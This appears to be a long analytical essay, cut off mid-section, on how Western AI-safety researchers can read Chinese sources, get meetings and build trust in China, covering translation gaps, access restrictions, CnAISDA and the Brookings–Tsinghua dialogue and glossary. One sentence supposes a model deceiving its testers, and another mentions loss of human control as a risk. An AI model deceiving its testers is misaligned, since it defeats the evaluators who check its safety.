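### Noticing what is missing

Chinese ministries publish many of their statements in English, and the English can differ from the Chinese. In January 2025 Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, spoke by phone with Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. In the Chinese account, Wang used the phrase *hao zi wei zhi*, which as a warning means roughly that Rubio had better know what he was doing or face the consequences. The official English version was "I hope you will act accordingly", according to Pearls and Irritations' *‘Hawkish’ interpretations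 rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*. Rubio later denied that Wang had warned him.

In *What's Lost in Translation?*, Mokry studied such discrepancies by comparing 91 Chinese foreign policy statements with their official English translations. The Lowy Institute quotes her finding that in 70% of the substantive differences (not 70% of the statements), the Chinese version signalled more "illegitimate ambitions" than the English one. Deliberate softening is only one possible cause. *'Translators and traitors'*, from the University of Technology Sydney, notes that the foreign ministry's translations vary in quality, are often based on edited paraphrases and address a different audience.

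Johnston found that American officials made Xi sound more aggressive than he was, while Mokry found that Chinese translators made their government sound less aggressive than it was. Because these biases run in opposite directions, someone who relies on English can't apply a single correction. Software should be good at comparing the Chinese and English versions of a statement and listing every difference. The Lowy Institute criticizes Australia's intelligence agencies for using AI for a different task, picking out important items from a large volume of material.

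Neither fluency in Chinese nor machine translation helps with sources that China withholds or closes to foreigners. Victor, a US defence analyst, describes how China restricted its sources up to 2024. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to CNKI, an archive of Chinese academic journals, theses and statistical yearbooks. Some access returned in 2024, but several journals on national security stayed closed. Beijing also limited foreign access to company records in the Wind database. Since 2021 the authorities have put only a fraction of court rulings online. MERICS, a think tank in Berlin, found that ministries published 88% of their top-level policy documents in 2015 but only 68% in 2022. The withheld documents included the new five-year plan for science and innovation.

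Even a fluent reader of Chinese needs access to the sources. Johnston took many of his counts from the CNKI database, so someone without access to it could not have repeated them. A reader who follows Chinese policy may notice that a plan normally published every five years has not appeared, but to learn what is in it, they need to find someone who has seen it and is willing to talk. Restrictions on sources therefore make part of the reading problem a problem of access. Contacts can be hard to reach because Chinese academics need their university's approval for foreign trips and collaborations, and in 2020 universities began applying the rule to online events. A contact who passes on unpublished material may also take a serious legal risk.

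### Are there too few readers?

A Lowy Institute article argues that AI makes a shortage of Mandarin speakers more harmful. If nobody in an office can check the software's summaries against the Chinese originals, all the analysts rely on the same summaries, with the same mistakes. A Chinese exam in Sydney in March 2026 had only one candidate. Months later the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, was advertising several jobs for Mandarin speakers. In 2015 fewer than 400 students without a Chinese family background took Chinese in their last year of school. Many people who grew up with the language can't easily get security jobs, because vetting treats continuing ties abroad as a risk.

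That last point also applies to AI safety. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automation makes the remaining tasks more valuable, and checking is one of them. But one good checker can serve many analysts, and there is far less Chinese writing on AI risk than an intelligence agency has to sift. Australia's shortage is therefore weak evidence of how many readers AI safety needs.

As early as 2006, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lost in Translation* reported that many of the people producing American intelligence on China were not proficient in Chinese and had spent little time in the country. It attributed part of America's ignorance about China to these gaps rather than to Chinese secrecy.

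Governments have hired many Chinese speakers since then, but Messingschlager argues in *Lost in translation* that they still misread Beijing. He distinguishes competence (data and language) from expertise (context and judgment). His example is Xi's 2021 "common prosperity" campaign, which Western headlines called a return to Maoism even though Chinese officials said it did not mean egalitarianism or robbing the rich. He blames such misreadings on a lack of historical knowledge and on bureaucracies that reward speed and discourage dissent. The example only partly supports him, because headline writers are not a foreign ministry's China specialists and official reassurances don't prove what the leadership intended.

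A RAND report from October 2025 offers a closer test, because it criticised people who read Chinese well. According to Pearls and Irritations, RAND's analysts accused several influential China experts of choosing more hawkish English than the Chinese justified. Rush Doshi, who later served on Joe Biden's National Security Council, had translated xianshouqi, a term from a board game, as "offensive moves". The analysts preferred "taking the initiative". An article co-written by Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, had cited a military textbook for the claim that Xi meant "violent" when he called China's contradictions with the West "very sharp". The analysts thought "acute" or "pointed" was a better translation, since Xi was speaking about ideology. Better translation wouldn't settle whether the textbook is an authoritative guide to what Xi meant.

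RAND later withdrew the report after an outcry over its passages on Taiwan, according to The Wire's *The Many Blunders of Trump's China Policy*. The withdrawal is a reason to treat the criticisms as one side of an argument, although the translations did not cause it. Still, if experts can disagree this much about a board-game term, an organisation that hires one fluent reader gets only one interpretation. Johnston suggests blind peer review for translations that could affect policy, along with notes that set out the alternatives. Both would need at least a second reader, though perhaps only for a few hours at a time.

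Members of the effective altruism community asked fifteen China researchers some of these questions in about 2022. Twelve worked at universities and three at think tanks, nearly all of them in Europe. Almost all thought Chinese was important, but they disagreed about how much a researcher needs. One wanted people to be able to follow professional conversations, while another thought studying China did not require advanced Chinese. A third said that English sources are enough to understand what scholars already know, but that adding something new almost always takes Chinese. Another, who advised Western politicians, mostly relied on existing research and concentrated on what the politicians did not know.

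Most of the interviewees doubted that translation software could replace language skill, because they didn't think a researcher could separate the language from the context needed to ask good questions. One regularly used it to skim documents, but said that a reader still has to know the right keywords and notice when the output looks odd. The software has improved a lot since the interviews, so their doubts about its accuracy count for less now than their point about context. The interviewers found most of the fifteen through their own networks, and academics may set a higher standard for language than people who brief officials.

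The researchers also valued personal relationships in China, which gave them understanding that documents do not provide and helped them reach people for research. Those relationships took time to build. One researcher went to China for a year of fieldwork and spent the first six months trying to reach the right people, without conducting any interviews.

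## Getting a meeting: what opens and closes doors in China

A foreigner who wants to ask about the documents they have read needs a Chinese institution that is willing and allowed to host them. A scholar writing for the Cato Institute describes a visit where the host was willing but lacked permission, a problem that better Chinese would not have solved. The scholar flew to China for a security conference they had enjoyed two years earlier, and learned on landing that the host school needed higher-level approval to receive any foreigners. Only domestic academics could attend the sessions, so the scholar's talk was cancelled and they spent two days sightseeing and chatting informally.

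### What the host needs

Chinese academics need university approval for foreign contacts, and some institutions add their own rules. Times Higher Education's *Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars* (2020) reports that Peking University wanted documents and at least 15 days' notice before staff or students joined a foreign webinar. South China Morning Post's *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could harm policy’* describes stricter rules, citing a proposal to a national political advisory body by Jia Qingguo, who teaches international relations at Peking University. He wrote that some institutions required two people to approve a meeting with foreigners, required a detailed report afterwards, and barred their experts from meeting the same foreigner more than twice a year. This limit makes it hard for one Western specialist to build a relationship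 alone, though an organisation with several people whom the Chinese side knows might have them take turns.

Diamond and Schell, in an older account, report that Chinese think tanks and universities must get central government approval for dialogues, and that several long-standing Track II dialogues had shrunk or stopped. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022) adds that "foreign affairs disciplines" and information security protocols constrain scholars alongside the published rules. It also cautions that tighter rules don't necessarily mean Beijing wants fewer academic ties, since they often result from domestic politics, such as the anti-corruption campaign. An institute may therefore turn a visitor away for reasons unrelated to the visitor.

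A host with good ties to a ministry can probably get permission sooner. Kennedy (2024) thanks the US State Department and China's foreign ministry for handling visas quickly for a scholars' dialogue in Beijing and Washington. An acknowledgement is weak evidence, but one would expect it if permission comes from higher authorities. Language skill does little to speed up permission. Someone who reads Chinese can look up the host's current rules and draft a request that the approving office can use unchanged, but a bilingual colleague might do this in a few hours.

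### Rank, affiliation and introductions

A visitor's position affects how senior an official they can meet. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, names Vice Premier He Lifeng as the most logical counterpart for Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, because the two already deal with each other on economic issues. The timing and level of an invitation may similarly affect whom China sends abroad. China sent a vice minister of science to the 2023 AI summit in Britain, after what its leaders believed was a last-minute invitation. It sent a vice premier to the 2025 summit in Paris, after an early invitation at leader level. Sheehan thinks the Paris summit's different emphasis may also explain why China sent a more senior official.

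Affiliation can also close doors. USCET (2026) reports that China has denied visas to some American scholars because of their work. A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 requires visa and border officials to enforce entry bans on foreigners on Beijing's countermeasures or "unreliable entity" lists. It also makes anyone who writes a letter of invitation responsible for the truth of its contents (translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). China's 2017 law on foreign NGOs had already raised the potential costs for outside groups that organise exchanges in the country, according to China Focus' *Trying Times for Track II Diplomacy*. Chinese professors therefore have good reason to invite only people they know or whom a trusted colleague recommends.

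At this step, speaking Chinese probably helps most with finding an introducer, because a visitor can get to know assistants, junior researchers and journalists who don't work in English. American diplomats told GAO that language skills gave them better access, but this is only partial evidence because, unlike a researcher from a small nonprofit, they held posts that already entitled them to ask for meetings.

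### The state of relations

Official talks have sometimes stopped after political crises, but unofficial ones can continue when relations are tense. In September 2026 the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models and threatened sanctions. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) still found an active network of dialogues between American and Chinese experts at think tanks and universities.

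Bad relations also discourage the Western side. Before the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, an analyst quoted in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* said it had become increasingly difficult to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI, but a positive signal from the summit could change this. Neither fluent Chinese nor a good contact affects when relations improve, but a group that already has a host and knows the approval process can move quickly when they do.

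### Travel rules for Chinese AI experts

Beijing has for years restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, executives of state firms and prominent university researchers. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing had extended the restrictions to private AI companies. According to the story, carried in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), some founders, researchers and executives now need official approval to travel abroad. Previously, some engineers at private firms only had to report their trips. The authorities select people partly for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer.

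In September, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short trips. Both Bloomberg stories rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions cover.

The September regulation separately lets ministries stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, writing for the law firm Han Kun, say that nobody may lose permission to leave solely because of their occupation or employer. If Bloomberg is right, though, officials already require some people to ask for approval because of the work they do. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*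 (2026) that outsiders will learn how Beijing uses the regulation only once there are cases.

A Western organiser who wants DeepSeek engineers at a workshop in London should expect that some won't be able to come. Holding the workshop in China avoids the need for exit approval, but the host then needs permission to receive foreigners, and some foreigners are afraid to go. *Clouded Vision*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites the broad definition of state secrets in China's new anti-espionage law as a particular worry for scholars doing fieldwork. It also reports that Chinese sources have become more reluctant to talk to foreigners one on one. A foreigner who speaks Chinese can do without an interpreter, but speaking the language doesn't remove the source's fear of government scrutiny.

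### Rules and pressures in the West

The United States also has rules about contact. *Chinese Officials Must Notify U.S. Before Making Contacts* (Lee, 2019) reported that Chinese officials had to notify the State Department before contacting American academics and researchers. Washington has also cancelled the visas of Chinese scholars with government links. One was Zhu Feng, whom an American academic had met at Track II dialogues. According to WJCT's *Visas Are The Newest Weapon In U.S.-China Rivalry*, the academic valued him as a source because China's foreign ministry and military valued him. The government ties that make a scholar worth meeting can therefore also lead Washington to cancel his visa.

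Some of the pressure against engaging with China is informal. The scholar who wrote *Clouded Vision* once asked five young scholars and scientists to join a delegation to a health forum, with the hosts paying. Two never replied and three declined after showing interest, so the scholar declined as well. Some American universities now forbid faculty to accept Chinese money for flights and hotels because they fear losing federal research funding. Former US officials, who often have the rank to get a good meeting, are also discouraged from engaging with China.

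In December 2024, the United States and China narrowed their science and technology agreement to official research in the hard sciences, so American scholars outside government can no longer rely on it when they ask for help with access. A funder can solve some access problems cheaply, for instance by paying for travel when a university won't let the hosts cover it.

### Who is heard

Even a successful meeting request may lead to the wrong person. Sheehan finds that the people in China's AI bureaucracy who are best placed to engage with Americans often have little real power, and that those with power often lack the experience or inclination to deal with outsiders. He suggests different counterparts for different subjects.

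| Subject | Body | Tie to the leadership | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing of advanced models | CAC and its subordinate bodies | CAC is the office of a party commission that Cai Qi chairs | Mainly domestic work; little experience with foreign officials on technical matters |
| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | He Lifeng used to run it; Ding Xuexiang's duties include it | Its role in coordinating AI policy isn't public, and its effectiveness is unclear |
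| Where the science is heading | MOST | It houses the office of a party commission that Ding Xuexiang chairs | Only an indirect part in domestic AI regulation |

Sheehan calls parts of this map informed speculation and says he has never arranged government talks. His account of the CAC matters most for AI safety. For years the CAC focused mainly on political content, but its subordinate bodies have recently begun to address other dangers. In 2025 two of them, the standards group TC260 and the cybersecurity coordinator CNCERT, published a framework that gives significant attention to extreme risks such as loss of human control. A new TC260 working group is now turning the framework into technical standards.

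Meeting the people who draft those standards may be more important than meeting a professor who speaks at every international conference. Spoken Chinese might also be especially useful with them, if they have had less reason to work in English. But a foreigner would have to get the meeting first, and language skill alone is unlikely to persuade a party body to grant one.

Experts outside the ministries can also have influence. In *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, Mokry (2025) argues that their influence depends on how close they are to the party-state and how clearly the leadership signals that it wants advice. Analysts at provincial and municipal institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong had few ties to the central government, but their ideas influenced Beijing's growing emphasis on reforming global economic governance because, from 2015, the leadership was asking think tanks for input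 and increasing their budgets.

After 2016 the Chinese Communist Party tightened ideological control over universities and made it harder for academics to travel and meet foreigners. Some scholars with close official ties still influenced China's shift toward launching global initiatives. One of them, Wang Yiwei, had argued in 2016 that China should learn from how America built its influence by offering solutions to international problems.

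Mokry traces ideas from expert writing into official rhetoric, which is better evidence of influence than an expert's reputation. But a scholar can be the first to publish an idea because they correctly guessed where policy was going, and a change in rhetoric isn't necessarily a change in policy. Her cases also concern foreign policy, and experts may matter more, or less, on a technical subject like AI.

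If she is right, a contact's value changes over time. A modest institute that Beijing has just asked for advice may be more useful than a famous scholar officials no longer consult. Some signs of these changes are public, in funding calls, party guidelines and leaders' speeches. Language skill therefore helps with access indirectly, because someone who follows these documents in Chinese can tell a delegation whom to ask to meet.

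### CnAISDA as a test

Several people in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, are both easy to meet and influential. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) places Tsinghua at the centre of CnAISDA because the association's listed phone number and address are both there.

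Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, has received a public letter of praise from Xi. In 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI and sits on a national AI governance committee. Fu Ying presented CnAISDA in Paris and in an English-language newspaper article, though she doesn't appear on its website.

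Sheehan traces the association's origins to 2024, when the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes and China did not want to be left out. Foreign AI policy contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed their government to create one.

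Parts of the bureaucracy competed to run the new body, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes that seemed to be bidding for the role. The government settled on an association of existing institutions, CnAISDA, which meant it did not have to choose between the competitors. The association launched in Paris in February 2025. Sheehan heard that it comes under the NDRC, and *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that an NDRC official has publicly confirmed the government's backing.

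This history gives the access view some support. Foreigners with Chinese contacts explained the condition for an invitation, and the Chinese experts who used this information had spent years signing joint statements and attending summits with Western colleagues. But the message came with a possible seat in an international group, and Singer and colleagues think official backing came mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions. The same contacts might have achieved much less with only a warning about AI.

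In 2025, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget that outsiders could find, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although several of its members did. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in English. Sheehan doubts that the association has clear power beyond that of its members. American organisations face a further obstacle because BAAI is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names.

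Foreigners can meet people from this circle fairly easily. Tsinghua University describes an AI safety workshop with more than 70 participants, including delegates from Britain, the United States and India and science officials from foreign embassies. When planning a meeting, it helps to look at what a CnAISDA expert does outside the association. Xue, for example, advises the State Council, which is a better reason to seek him out than his CnAISDA connection.

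### Ideas that arrive without a meeting

Hosts, visas and introductions would matter much less if Western ideas reached China in print anyway. The study in AI Frontiers is the best evidence that they do. A research fellow collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four essays on advanced AI:

- *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls for an American AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project;
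- *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors argue that states may deter one another from building superintelligence;
- *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about an American-Chinese race to superintelligence;
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the main dangers of powerful AI and possible defences.

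The last two each attracted more than 20 Chinese articles and probably over a million readers. Aschenbrenner's essay had 13 articles and *Superintelligence Strategy* had six, with readerships in the hundreds of thousands. Most sources received between 1,000 and 100,000 views. AI-focused accounts on the messaging app WeChat had the widest reach, along with Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where threads on Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views.

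Chinese editors found the essays, translated or summarised them, and published them to audiences that a foreign nonprofit could hardly reach. They did not need a Western group to arrange this. The finding is therefore a reason not to fund either more translation into Chinese or meetings held only to explain basic ideas about AI risk.

Readership is weak evidence of influence, however. View counts don't show who read an article or whether any readers were officials. *AI Frontiers* calls the coverage sympathetic, but 85% of the sources were neutral, meaning they took no position. Some interest had little to do with safety, since Aschenbrenner's essay got a second wave of coverage when his hedge fund did well. State-affiliated organizations gave the essays little coverage. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two of them, and a state-backed think tank discussed another.

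The Chinese versions also often left out competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Only 43% of the sources mentioned it, and for Amodei's essay the figure was 18%. One financial outlet translated nearly the whole essay but dropped the paragraph that names the Communist Party as a threat. The study attributes such cuts mostly to the choices of writers and editors, not to state orders. A Chinese expert who knows the essay only from that translation could come to a meeting with a mistaken idea of what Western colleagues think about China.

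The study suggests that academics and journalists then carry these ideas to regulators, but this is harder to establish. The idea of loss of control has clearly reached Chinese officials, since the 2025 framework discusses it and Xi mentioned it at the World AI Conference in 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* calls that his first known reference to it as a risk specific to AI, but finds it unclear whether he means what Western safety researchers mean. Essays, meetings and China's own scientists could each have brought the idea to officials. To distinguish between these routes, someone would have to trace a distinctive proposal from one essay through Chinese expert writing into a draft standard, and find out whether the experts involved had also met the essay's authors.

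A Western group that only wants Chinese engineers to hear a warning can publish it in English, although an unknown nonprofit shouldn't expect the attention that Amodei gets. But the group has to ask someone if it wants to know why a draft standard leaves out a particular test, or which parts of the warning an adviser privately doubts.

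## Being believed: trust, standing and shared interest in unofficial dialogues

An adviser in Beijing who agrees to a meeting may still only recite published positions. The adviser needs a reason to risk sharing private doubts with a visitor. People who organise dialogues between the United States and China often call that reason trust, but they use the word for several different things.

### What trust can mean

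Personal trust between experts grows through repeated meetings, and one indiscreet article can end it. This trust does little to create trust between governments, because the experts don't control what their governments do.

People can also be confident that the other side understands a danger without trusting its intentions. If a Chinese scientist explains in detail how a model might deceive its testers, an American can conclude that at least one person in China understands the problem, even if neither of them knows what the Chinese government would do about it. Standing comes from office, expertise or a record of reliability, and people often have it before the first meeting. A former defence official may get a hearing even from people who distrust everything the official's government does.

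Fluent Chinese probably helps most with personal trust, since it lets a visitor talk to a counterpart over dinner without an interpreter listening, but it gives Beijing no reason to believe American promises.

### How much trust cooperation needs

RAND bases its case for early relationships on the Cold War. The United States shared the technology for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, called permissive action links, with the Soviet Union because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. RAND argues that earlier contact between experts helped make this possible, and that a lack of contact impeded similar sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured it. But RAND compares very few cases, and it mentions another reason for refusing Pakistan: American policymakers feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at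 higher readiness.

RAND wants modest contact, in which experts could attend the same meetings and restate what they already agree on. RAND is wary of technical exchanges because many safety techniques also make models more capable. For example, a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could help someone train a model to do so.

Sheehan calls trust between the two powers unrealistic and unnecessary, and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and any binding agreement would be a bonus. Talks would help both sides get better at safety and let each see what the other is doing. Without that information, leaders on both sides will assume that the other is neglecting safety to win. Sheehan would share more than RAND would, including approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities.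 He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

Sheehan accepts that American officials can't take their Chinese counterparts' word when they say they treat a risk seriously. But he thinks it often becomes obvious in conversation whether they have put real thought into it. Such thought doesn't guarantee action, but knowing whether it has happened, together with an analysis of China's interests, helps predict what China might do.

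R. David Edelman, a former US official, takes part in the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants terrorists to use AI to make biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. People outside government can work out ideas on such subjects at length, which officials are too busy to do, and governments can disown the results.

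These positions are more compatible than they sound, because only RAND uses "trust" to mean trust between experts. Sheehan's method also seems to need some personal trust, because an official who reads from a script reveals little about what anyone in the ministry understands. In practice, the positions differ on how much to invest in contacts during a year when the two governments have nothing to negotiate. RAND's argument supports paying for contacts anyway. Someone who thinks dialogue depends mostly on shared interest could reasonably wait until a shared danger brings the right people together, at the risk that those people will not know each other.

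### Safety as a pretext for containment

Chinese participants also want to know what Americans intend by talking about safety. Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, and has taken part in the dialogue from the start. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she calls the main obstacles "less technical than political". She thinks official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet.

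Sheehan, by contrast, wants to keep safety talks separate from export controls, and says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade one for the other. Xiao's request is smaller because it concerns only the timing of restrictions. But an American government that sees no link between chips and safety has little reason to delay a sanction for a meeting. Private groups cannot settle this disagreement, however well their members know each other.

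In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai says China can support shared risk terminology, compatible formats for evaluating models and exchanges on testing methods (Cai, 2026). She says it can't accept one country's test results as an international standard, or safety evaluations that serve as "a pretext for intrusive audits" of a model's weights or training data. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange.

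US technology policy helps explain her concern. In an interview, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai describes three successive US administrations limiting China's access to technology, first by targeting particular firms, then by targeting chips and chipmaking equipment, and now by competing for influence over the AI systems that other countries adopt. She also observes that American companies that put more weight on the safety of advanced models, such as Anthropic, have supported strict controls on chip exports. A Chinese expert who hears the same people call for both safety and chip controls could reasonably suspect that a safety proposal is meant to slow China down.

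Both texts are public, and Cai wrote the first for a state newspaper that foreigners read, so they may be firmer than what she would say in private. Still, they suggest that a Western visitor's views on export controls may affect how Chinese colleagues hear a warning about AI. Speaking Chinese well doesn't remove the suspicion, but it may help the visitor notice it.

RAND worries about leaking American technical knowledge and Cai about exposing Chinese models, but both think the two countries could discuss how to report AI incidents and how to manage or classify risks. Neither side would have to open its systems to discuss these subjects, so they suit people who don't yet trust each other.

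### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings-CISS dialogue on AI and national security is a good test of these arguments because it has lasted through three American administrations and its participants have described how it works. It grew out of a session on AI at a Beijing forum in July 2019, after which Brookings approached Fu Ying, the head of CISS. The first round took place that October, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026.

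Both teams had standing from the start or soon gained it. Colin Kahl, who led the American side from about 2023, had been under secretary of defense for policy. Tsinghua CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024) lists two retired senior colonels from China's National Defense University among the Chinese participants, along with academics and think-tank researchers. It adds that "a few important team members" prefer not to be named.

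Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained its methods at a January 2025 webinar (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025, automated transcript). The teams agreed at the start to keep a low profile, and they published nothing about their discussions for the first few years. That took some pressure off the participants, who could try out ideas without having to defend them in public. Xiao's article shows why this still matters to them. She wants researchers to be able to talk without worrying that it will make future travel harder or cause trouble for their employers.

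Meserole also credits side conversations and dinners. The teams had met in person before the pandemic moved them online, and he thinks those early relationships helped the dialogue continue. Someone who speaks Chinese might get more out of such a dinner. But the three Chinese panellists at the webinar all discussed weapons, definitions and machine intelligence in English. They had agreed to speak publicly in English, so they may have been unusually comfortable with it, and we can't tell from the webinar how much the rest of the team holds back.

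#### Memos and war games

Before the first rounds, each side circulated memos on how it understood various topics. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. A country that believes the other doesn't know about these failures and isn't guarding against them has a reason to cut corners on its own safeguards. Reading the other team's memo made that belief harder to hold. He says this helped the participants answer people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready, though he doesn't give an example of a decision that changed.

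The memos fit Sheehan's account well, because they gave each team evidence of what the other understood without either having to believe a promise. Reading alone would have been a poor substitute, because the Chinese team wrote its memo for this exchange, so an outside analyst could not have looked it up.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the scenarios. She began with simple hypothetical cases that drew people away from their prepared remarks. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and handled an AI mistake that threatened to escalate a conventional war. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that players couldn't tell which country had caused the accident, which let them discuss a dangerous failure without accusing anyone.

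The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found the choices informative because each team proposed the dangers it worried about most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that nearly everyone kept stressing the need for human control. However, agreement in a game may be a poor guide to what generals would do in a war. Schneider said nobody in the dialogue could speak for either military. She also said the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable statements from China.

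#### What the participants learned

The teams also disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human thinking across most tasks. Ryan Hass of Brookings had the impression that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about it. Dong Ting of CISS attributed the gap to different philosophical traditions and to pressure on Chinese start-ups to make money quickly. Lu doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. Xiao then pointed out that some Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming and that the subject was fiercely debated in China.

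An American who had met only Lu might have reported that China doesn't expect AGI. Such impressions also become outdated quickly. In September 2026, Xiao wrote that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, another leading Chinese AI company, had both discussed AGI publicly. Someone who follows Chinese technical interviews would have noticed that change without attending a meeting, and could have asked better questions at the next one.

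Xiao thinks the dialogue built understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the governments limited its progress. She said new sanctions made the meetings harder. Hass has described the progress as jagged, with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and others that achieve a lot. These judgments all come from people who run or take part in the dialogue, so they are good evidence of whether the participants trust each other but weaker evidence of whether that trust changed any policy.

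### A glossary that both sides had to write

The dialogue's most concrete product is a glossary of AI terms. Early on, the participants noticed that they lacked shared definitions and so couldn't be sure what the other side meant. Tsinghua CISS reports that by February 2023 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and that the teams had agreed on 25 to interpret jointly. They discussed the first six in Munich in February 2024, and Brookings published its version on 30 August that year.

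The American and Chinese teams' definitions appear in separate glossaries, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The experts chose to compare their definitions rather than agree on a single wording that might have hidden their differences.

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
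| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input, even if an operator can override it | No single definition; separates "unacceptable" weapons, which states should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and use tested weapons they have trained with | Not an official military term; humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike |
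| Chain of command | The line of commanding officers from superior to subordinate | The closest Chinese term is "command relationship", which may change with the needs of an operation |

An American negotiator who hears that China wants to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons could think Beijing is offering far more than it is. The Chinese glossary takes its definition of unacceptable weapons from a working paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022. Such a weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention, be impossible to stop once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that chooses its own targets but can be switched off is autonomous by the American definition, yet it seems to fall outside the Chinese category of unacceptable weapons.

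This is probably the best evidence in the dialogue for the importance of language. A literal translation of the Chinese position would be accurate and still give the wrong impression. The same problem exists within English. The American glossary defines existential risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's people, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. AI safety researchers normally reserve the term for human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, so they too would need to check the definition before using it with this group.

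A skilled analyst could have done part of this work alone, by finding published Chinese definitions and comparing them with the American equivalents. The Chinese team took many of its definitions from public texts, including a military dictionary, a military encyclopaedia, a national technical standard and the UN working paper.

But an analyst could not have written all of the Chinese entries. The team had no official definition of meaningful human control to copy, so it gave its own understanding. Someone also had to decide which of several published definitions the Chinese experts would endorse, and explain the choice. Dong, who joined the dialogue through this work in 2023, told the webinar that the aim went beyond agreeing on definitions. China Daily quotes her as saying, "It's about understanding why we define things differently."

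Dong also said that work on terminology gave the two sides something to discuss when substantive dialogue between the countries had become harder. The glossary therefore depended on the relationships and also helped to sustain them. The work was slow, but Xiao said the teams took encouragement from the five official nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

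The work continued at the dialogue's 12th round, in February 2025, where the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk. Each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Both glossaries are online in English, so a visitor can learn about these differences in an afternoon without speaking Chinese or having a contact at Tsinghua.

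### Who deserves credit for the 2024 nuclear statement?

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that it was the first time China had said so. If a private dialogue brought this about, that would be strong evidence for the value of trust between experts.

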